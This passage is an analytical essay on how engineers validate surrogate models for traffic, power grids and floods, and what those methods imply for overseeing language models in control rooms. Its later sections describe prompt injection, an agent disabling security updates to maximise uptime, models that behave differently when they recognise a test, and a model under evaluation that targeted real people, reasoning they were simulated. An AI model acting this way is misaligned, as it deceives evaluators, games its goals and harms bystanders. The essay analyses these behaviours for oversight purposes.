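Different trips can produce the same traffic counts. Suppose 1,000 cars an hour cross a bridge. In one model the drivers are all commuting to the city centre, and in another they are all passing through on long journeys. Both models match the count exactly, so both have a GEH of zero, and a planner can't use the count to choose between them. But if the city opens a tram line to the centre, the commuter model might predict 300 fewer cars on the bridge and the other almost no change.

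Planners often adjust the table of trips between zones until the simulated flows fit the counts, so a good fit to those same counts is weak evidence that the model is accurate. TAG calls for separate validation counts and limits how far the adjustment may distort the original trips.

TAG's answer to the bridge problem is a response test, which it calls a realism test. The planner raises the cost of fuel, typically by 10%, and calculates the elasticity of distance driven:

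$$e=\frac{\ln(T_1/T_0)}{\ln(C_1/C_0)}$$

$T$ is the total distance cars travel, $C$ is the fuel cost, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the values before and after the change. The elasticity should lie between −0.25 and −0.35, so a 10% rise in fuel cost should cut driving by about 2.4% to 3.3%. There are similar tests for public transport fares and journey times. Few response tests for river models have a numerical range like this.

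A planner could not run this test on the Paris emulator, because it has no input for fuel prices. The planner would have to test the underlying simulation and then check separately that the emulator reproduces the simulation's response to the one kind of policy it covers.

### Grid models and the record of real disturbances

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the power grid. Once the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves a standard, grid companies in the United States must follow it or face penalties.

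NERC's standard MOD-033 covers the models that planners use to study the grid years ahead. At least once every 24 months, the planner must compare its power flow model with the real grid, for example with a snapshot the control room has estimated from measurements. It must also compare its model of fast changes with a recorded disturbance, or with the next suitable one if none occurs in that time. NERC sets no numerical threshold for unacceptable differences, so the planner writes its own guidelines for identifying and resolving them. Under a companion standard, MOD-026, owners of large generators verify their voltage control models against measured responses, normally every ten years.

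These standards cover whether the grid's lines, loads and machines are described correctly. They do not obviously cover the method used to solve the equations, so a surrogate that works from a correct description may fall outside them. A planner that relies on a surrogate for its studies should still include it in the comparison.

Regulators have changed their rules to account for solar farms, wind farms and batteries. These connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that convert their power to alternating current and whose behaviour depends on the manufacturer's software. In several disturbances, groups of solar plants cut their output, which planners' models had not predicted. In Order No. 901, issued in October 2023, FERC directed NERC to write standards for inverter-based plants, including requirements to share model data and to validate the models against actual behaviour.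 FERC approved new modelling standards for these plants in 2026.

The order also favoured models from an approved standard library. A neural network like the one NESO used to replace a wind farm model in Britain would not be in that library, so a US planner would probably have to seek approval for it or keep the original model.

NERC's standards for live grid operation have no equivalent for floods or roads. They require transmission operators to assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. Operators must also have written criteria for the quality of the analysis behind these assessments, a way to show that quality to the people on shift, and a plan for dealing with problems. An operator that screened outages with a surrogate would therefore need its own criteria for when to distrust the result, such as a limit on the balance residual. NERC does not prescribe the limit or test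 the surrogate in advance.

NERC's 2024 white paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Real-Time System Operations*, discusses the benefits and risks of AI tools in control rooms and the need for human operators to keep using their own judgement. It is advisory, so operators can ignore it without breaching a standard.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is a component that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The Act's introductory text narrows this to systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to operate, such as those that monitor water pressure.

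A surrogate that screens power line outages in a control room could plausibly fall within the category, as could one that decides when to close a motorway lane. A planner's traffic emulator probably does not, because it doesn't operate anything. Flood-warning models are probably excluded too, because they are not used to supply water. If so, they would have fewer duties than the outage and lane-closure models, even though their failure could kill the most people.

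Some surrogates may not count as AI systems. The European Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system, published in February 2025, exclude machine learning that only speeds up established physics simulations. Their example is a weather model that uses learned approximations for clouds and turbulence. The guidelines are not binding, and the boundary is unclear. A learned flux inside a conventional flood solver closely resembles the example, but an emulator that replaces the whole simulator is harder to classify. An LSTM trained on river gauge data does not speed up a simulation, so the exclusion probably does not cover it.

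Under the EU AI Act, suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their training data, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight, and declare how accurate the system is. The Act sets no minimum accuracy. For road traffic and utilities, the supplier assesses its own compliance without an outside body. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment, but changes that the supplier planned and documented at the start, such as scheduled retraining, do not.

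A supplier may also argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it only does preparatory work for a human decision. This exemption should not apply to an outage screener. A conventional solver checks the outages that the screener flags, but nobody checks the rest, so the screener materially affects the outcome.

These duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but that year the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to postpone them for this category to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly, but under the Act those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

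## What these practices suggest for overseeing less interpretable AI

Language models are beginning to reach the kind of control room that might also use a surrogate. NREL, a US energy laboratory, described its eGridGPT project as the first research effort to apply them to decisions in a grid control room. The laboratory, now called NLR, has since presented a tool that runs an AI model on local computers to help operators interpret alarms. A surrogate does one calculation, but an operator can ask a general-purpose language model for almost anything. The methods for checking surrogates suit some of those requests much better than others.

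### A switching plan and a flood summary

Suppose two lines each carry 300 MW to a town, a third is kept disconnected as a spare, and each line can carry 650 MW. An engineer asks a language model for a plan to take line 1 out of service for repair. The plan needs two steps, connecting the spare and disconnecting line 1, and the model could put them in either order.

| Stage | Open line 1, then close line 3 | Close line 3, then open line 1 |
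|---|---|---|
| Start | 300 MW on each of two lines | 300 MW on each of two lines |
| After one step | 600 MW on line 2 alone | 200 MW on each of three lines |
| After both steps | 300 MW on each of two lines | 300 MW on each of two lines |

Both plans end in the same state, and neither overloads a line. But the plan that opens line 1 first temporarily leaves the town on a single line, and a fault on that line would black out the town. A power flow solver can test every stage of a plan against the loss of any one line, and it would reject this plan in a fraction of a second. The result does not depend on who or what wrote the plan, so the operator can use this check without understanding the language model.

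The solver covers only part of the task. Its equations don't include a repair crew on line 3, who could be killed if that line is closed. Control rooms guard against this with work permits and interlocks, which block unsafe switching, and a machine-written plan should have to pass both. The solver also stops being an independent check if the language model prepares its input. If the model wrongly lists line 3 as available, the solver will approve a plan that nobody can carry out.

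Now suppose a flood duty officer asks the same model to condense a night's log of 60 gauge readings and 200 phone messages into ten sentences. A program can check each river level in the summary against the gauge database, but it can't reliably tell whether the summary left out an important call, such as a farmer's report of water seeping through an embankment. Such an omission could make the summary dangerous even if every sentence in it were true. To find the omission, the officer has to read the whole log, which is the work the summary is meant to save.

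| What the checks depend on | Surrogate | Switching plan | Flood summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted reference | Simulator, solver or gauge | Solver, and engineers' past plans | None, because good officers would write different summaries |
| A law that any answer must obey | Conservation of water, vehicles or power | Power balance and line limits | None, though quoted figures must match the gauges |
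| Bounded inputs | Usually a fixed list of numbers | Yes, if the model receives only grid data | No, because callers can say anything |
| A cheap independent check | Strong for grids, weaker for floods | Strong for power flows | None for omissions |
| A working fallback | The reference model, if staff maintain it | An engineer writes the plan | The officer reads the log, if there is time |
| Outside access to the model | Depends on the supplier | Useful, but the solver check works without it | More important, but weights alone reveal little |

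### Testing an answer that has no reference

Response tests can partly make up for the missing reference. A tester could take the log of a past flood, insert the farmer's message, and check that the new summary mentions it. The summary should still mention it after the tester adds 50 routine messages. Developers usually build randomness into a language model's output, so the tester has to run each case several times, which is rarely necessary with a surrogate.

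As with floods, the model would have to catch 59 such messages in a row to support a claim that it drops fewer than 5% of them, but a tester can write 59 different messages in a day. The result would apply only to the kinds of message the tester thought of.

Expert grading is a weaker substitute. If two experienced officers agree only 80% of the time on which messages belong in a summary, a model that agrees with one of them equally often may be as good as the other, and the grades can't show whether it is better.

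Unbounded inputs are a harder problem. A check such as the Mahalanobis distance works because every input is a number with a fixed meaning. Text has no equally dependable measure of distance. "The crew is clear of line 3" and "The crew is not clear of line 3" differ by one short word but require opposite answers.

The text an AI model processes can also be written to manipulate it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six security agencies from five countries wrote together, describes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will process, such as an email. A river model's failure rate on past storms is some guide to how it will handle the next one, because storms don't target its weak points. A failure rate measured on ordinary messages is little guide to how a model will handle an attacker who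 looks for its weak points.

For the switching plan, the agency can restore the bound by giving the model only the grid's measured state and accepting only a list of operations on named switches. The same input limit would not work for a flood summary, which needs broader input to be useful.

A second language model could check the log for omissions. This takes few resources, but the check may not be independent of the summariser. Suppose the summariser drops 5% of critical messages and the checker misses 10% of omissions. If their errors are unrelated, 0.5% of critical messages get past both. If both models tend to miss the same messages, up to 5% could. An emulator used to check the simulator it was trained on has the same weakness.

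### Who would carry the methods over

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, an article from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, divides oversight into auditing before deployment, monitoring during use and investigating incidents afterwards. These activities closely match what an agency does when it validates a surrogate, checks each live forecast and keeps a log of disagreements.

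A commentary on Energy Central, a website for the power industry, argues that nobody can definitively audit a language model or fix a fault in one, because the fault may come back in a slightly different form. It concludes that an AI agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the bulk grid, and that regulators should never treat agents like vetted and trained staff. It accepts that grid staff can use AI in other ways.

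The part about fixing faults is right and also applies to surrogates, which need new tests after each retraining. The argument is strongest where an agent acts directly on the grid. It is much weaker for a switching plan, because the solver tests each plan afresh and will catch a power flow fault that returns.

### Guarantees from a world model and a verifier

The solver check is a small version of a more ambitious proposal. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes AI systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee, and names three components that would produce it:

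- a world model, which describes how the AI system can affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states what counts as safe;
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of a violation. For the switching plan, the world model is the AC power flow equations with a list of the lines in service. The specification could be that no line exceeds its rating after the loss of any one line, and the verifier is a solver that simulates the loss of each line. This checks one plan at a time. A guarantee for the whole system would have to cover every plan that can reach the grid, which the agency could arrange by requiring every plan to pass the check first.

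The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Let $\varepsilon$ be the limit on the chance of a violation when the world model is adequate, and $\delta$ the chance that it is not. Then

$$P(\text{violation})\le\varepsilon+\delta$$

If the verifier guarantees an $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, but the list of lines in service is wrong one time in a hundred, the overall limit is about 1%. A better proof would not lower that limit, just as an emulator that matches its simulator more closely does not correct the simulator's errors.

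*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows for this uncertainty in two ways. The verifier can use several world models with a probability for each, which helps if one of them is close to the truth. The world model can also be cautious and assume a wider range of effects than is likely, but this can rule out safe actions. Suppose line 3 might carry only 550 MW in hot weather. After the switching, the loss of line 2 would put 600 MW on line 3, so a verifier using a cautious model would reject both plans and delay the repair, even if line 3 could have carried the load.

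The specification can also be wrong. A plan that disconnects the whole town satisfies the rule about line ratings, since no power flows. The Australian Signals Directorate gives a similar example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. Engineers can add a rule that every customer must stay connected, but they can't use a proof to find other rules they have forgotten.

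Critics of the programme focus on the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that proofs apply to fully specified rules and symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of such rules. He added that even with the rules, a prover would need more accurate data about the starting conditions than anyone is likely to have. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* had already answered part of this objection by arguing that the world model need not be complete, and that the detail it needs depends on the specification and the use.

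The disagreement is therefore about how many useful tasks a narrow world model can cover. Power flow is one of the best cases, because its equations are nearly exact. Floods are harder to model, because ground friction and the state of each embankment are uncertain. For the flood summary, a world model would have to predict how the officer will react to each wording, and nobody has a formal specification for "include everything the officer needs". Dickson's objection seems right about this kind of advice, but it is much weaker for tasks in which engineers already trust a simulator.

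### Advice from security agencies and nuclear regulators

Nine security agencies from seven countries give voluntary advice on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The advice treats predictive models, which typically run close to the equipment, differently from language models, which typically work on business networks, perhaps with data exported from the control system. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information.

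Much of the rest would suit a surrogate equally well:

- Check whether an established tool already meets the need.
- Set thresholds for returning to a system without AI, such as when the AI's performance drops too low.
- Send data out to the AI system without giving it a permanent way into the control network.
- Keep people involved where AI could actively control equipment.
- Train staff to check AI outputs against other sensors, and to keep the manual skills they would need if the AI failed.

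CISA also tells operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events. Suppose a tool processes 10,000 alarms, of which ten need action. If it flags nine of the ten and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, the operator gets about 209 flags, and only 4% of them need action. Reviewing those may still be far better than reading 10,000 alarms, but staff who expect most flags to be real will soon stop trusting the tool.

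The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance of May 2026 is stricter. It covers agents, which are AI systems that take actions as well as give answers, and says organisations should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access to critical systems. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the guidance tells organisations to assume agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. In August, after an agent acted in a way its user did not intend, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the limit to low-risk tasks and recommended that a person review and approve an agent's actions.

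Under this advice, a model that drafts a switching plan for an engineer to check would probably be acceptable, at least with the solver in between, but an agent that opens the breakers itself would not. It is harder to say whether the flood summary is low-risk. The tool only writes text, but an omission could lead an officer not to evacuate a street.

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), sorts AI systems by how much a failure would matter and how much the system does without people. It is neither a requirement nor formal guidance. Where failure could seriously affect safety, the main distinction is whether people can verify the output in a reasonable time before anyone acts on it. An engineer planning tomorrow's repair has time to check a surrogate's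 output by running the solver, but a flood officer with 200 messages and an hour to decide does not have time to check an AI summary of them, even if the tool is nominally only an adviser.

The regulators also give an example of a seemingly low-risk tool that can affect reactor safety. An AI system studies a turbine's maintenance records and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, each trip can shut down the reactor, and the extra shutdowns put needless demands on the reactor's safety systems. A tester who judged the tool only by how well it predicted maintenance needs would miss this effect.

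For a control room, the regulators suggest starting from existing standards, finding the gaps that AI leaves in them, and filling those gaps with conventional systems where possible. If a simple, well-understood program limits the AI's output to a safe range, the operator can trust the whole system without trusting the AI. The solver and the interlocks do this for the switching plan. The regulators also warn that people who see a system work well for months may stop checking it and so no longer provide a real backup.

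The regulators write that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that most AI systems are too complex for tests alone to give significant assurance of safety. Surrogates show that this is too pessimistic for some uses. Tests on independent cases that resemble live use put an upper limit on the failure rate. A limit of 5% may be enough for a river forecast that a forecaster will review, but it is far too high for a reactor. To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, testers would need about 30,000 consecutive tests without a failure, all of them like real use. The regulators' warning therefore applies most strongly to systems that must almost never fail or whose inputs nobody can sample fairly.

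According to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), an international project has reported on its first cycle, in which participants developed a use case for AI in real-time monitoring of nuclear plants.

### Models that suspect a test

A river LSTM gives the same forecast for the same weather whether the data come from a tester or the live feed, unless its developers deliberately build in a difference, as Volkswagen did with diesel engines whose software detected emissions tests. Every method for validating a surrogate relies on this consistency, because testers treat behaviour in the test as a fair sample of behaviour in use.

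That assumption is in doubt for the most capable language models. The Australian Signals Directorate warns in its guidance that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. Monitoring in live use may not make up for a misleading test, because several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor appear to be weakening, according to UK AISI's pre-deployment testing, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

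A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a system misbehaves in a share $p$ of real cases. It recognises a share $d$ of tests as tests and, in the worst case, never misbehaves in those. Each test then exposes the fault with probability $p(1-d)$, so $n$ clean tests show, with 95% confidence, only that

$$p\lesssim\frac{3}{n(1-d)}$$

A surrogate doesn't recognise when it is being tested, so 300 tests without a failure limit its failure rate to about 1%. If an AI model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well on those, the same 300 results limit its failure rate to only about 10%. If it recognises 99%, they rule out almost nothing. More tests of the same kind lower the limit only slowly, and testers can't be sure what share the model recognises.

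A model can recognise a test without behaving differently, so the worst case may be far too gloomy. The relevant property is evaluation invariance, which means that a model behaves the same way whether or not it treats the situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines the evidence that the AI company Anthropic published about its model Claude Mythos 5.2. The company's reviewers used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scored how far those readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The score reached the reporting threshold in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema found little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, an outsider can't tell how far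 to discount a good test result.

The opposite mistake happens too. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which a model under evaluation targeted real people who had nothing to do with the task. In replications, the model often reasoned that such people were part of a simulation, for reasons that did not hold up. Models from other developers showed similar results. The researchers recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The equivalent in a control room would be a model that treats a live flood as an exercise.

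The natural remedy is independent evidence from real use. Researchers exposed Volkswagen's software by measuring emissions on the road, and parallel running provides similar evidence about a forecasting model. It is less conclusive for an agent, which might pick up signs that nobody acts on its output. Checking a random sample of outputs after staff have begun to rely on the system avoids that problem, as long as nothing in the input marks the sampled cases. This is practical for the flood summary if an officer reads the full log for, say, one summary in twenty. The switching plan is better protected because the solver checks every plan, so a model would gain nothing by recognising a test.

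Monitoring also relies on the model's written reasoning, which surrogates do not produce. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, explain that developers now commonly use one language model to review another's actions, reasoning text, or both. They report that some of the properties this method depends on are weakening faster than they expected. Operators who use a model's reasoning as a safeguard should therefore retest that safeguard with each new model.

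### Validating a model that nobody can read

Like language models, surrogates are uninterpretable. Nobody can look at the weights of a river LSTM and explain why it forecasts 400 cubic metres a second for Tuesday. Hydrologists and grid engineers judged surrogates mainly by their behaviour. They tested them on withheld floods and unseen grid layouts, checked balance residuals and changed the inputs, and found serious faults that way. An agency that rejects a language model only because it is a black box would have to reject most surrogates for the same reason.

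The nuclear regulators see a real loss in black boxes, because reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits they use and quickly notice when one malfunctions. CISA encourages operators to explore tools that explain AI decisions, but calls it an open question whether such tools are adequate for operational technology. That question may take a long time to settle. Meanwhile, an agency can check a switching plan with a solver without an explanation of how the AI chose it.

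Reading a model's internals still helps in some cases. The weights of the Swiss river LSTMs showed a ceiling on their forecasts that an ordinary accuracy score did not reveal. For language models, internal readings are most needed when behaviour is a poor guide, either because nobody can check the answer or because the model may act differently in a test. Anthropic's reviewers used them for the second reason, to find awareness of a test that a model's written output might not mention.
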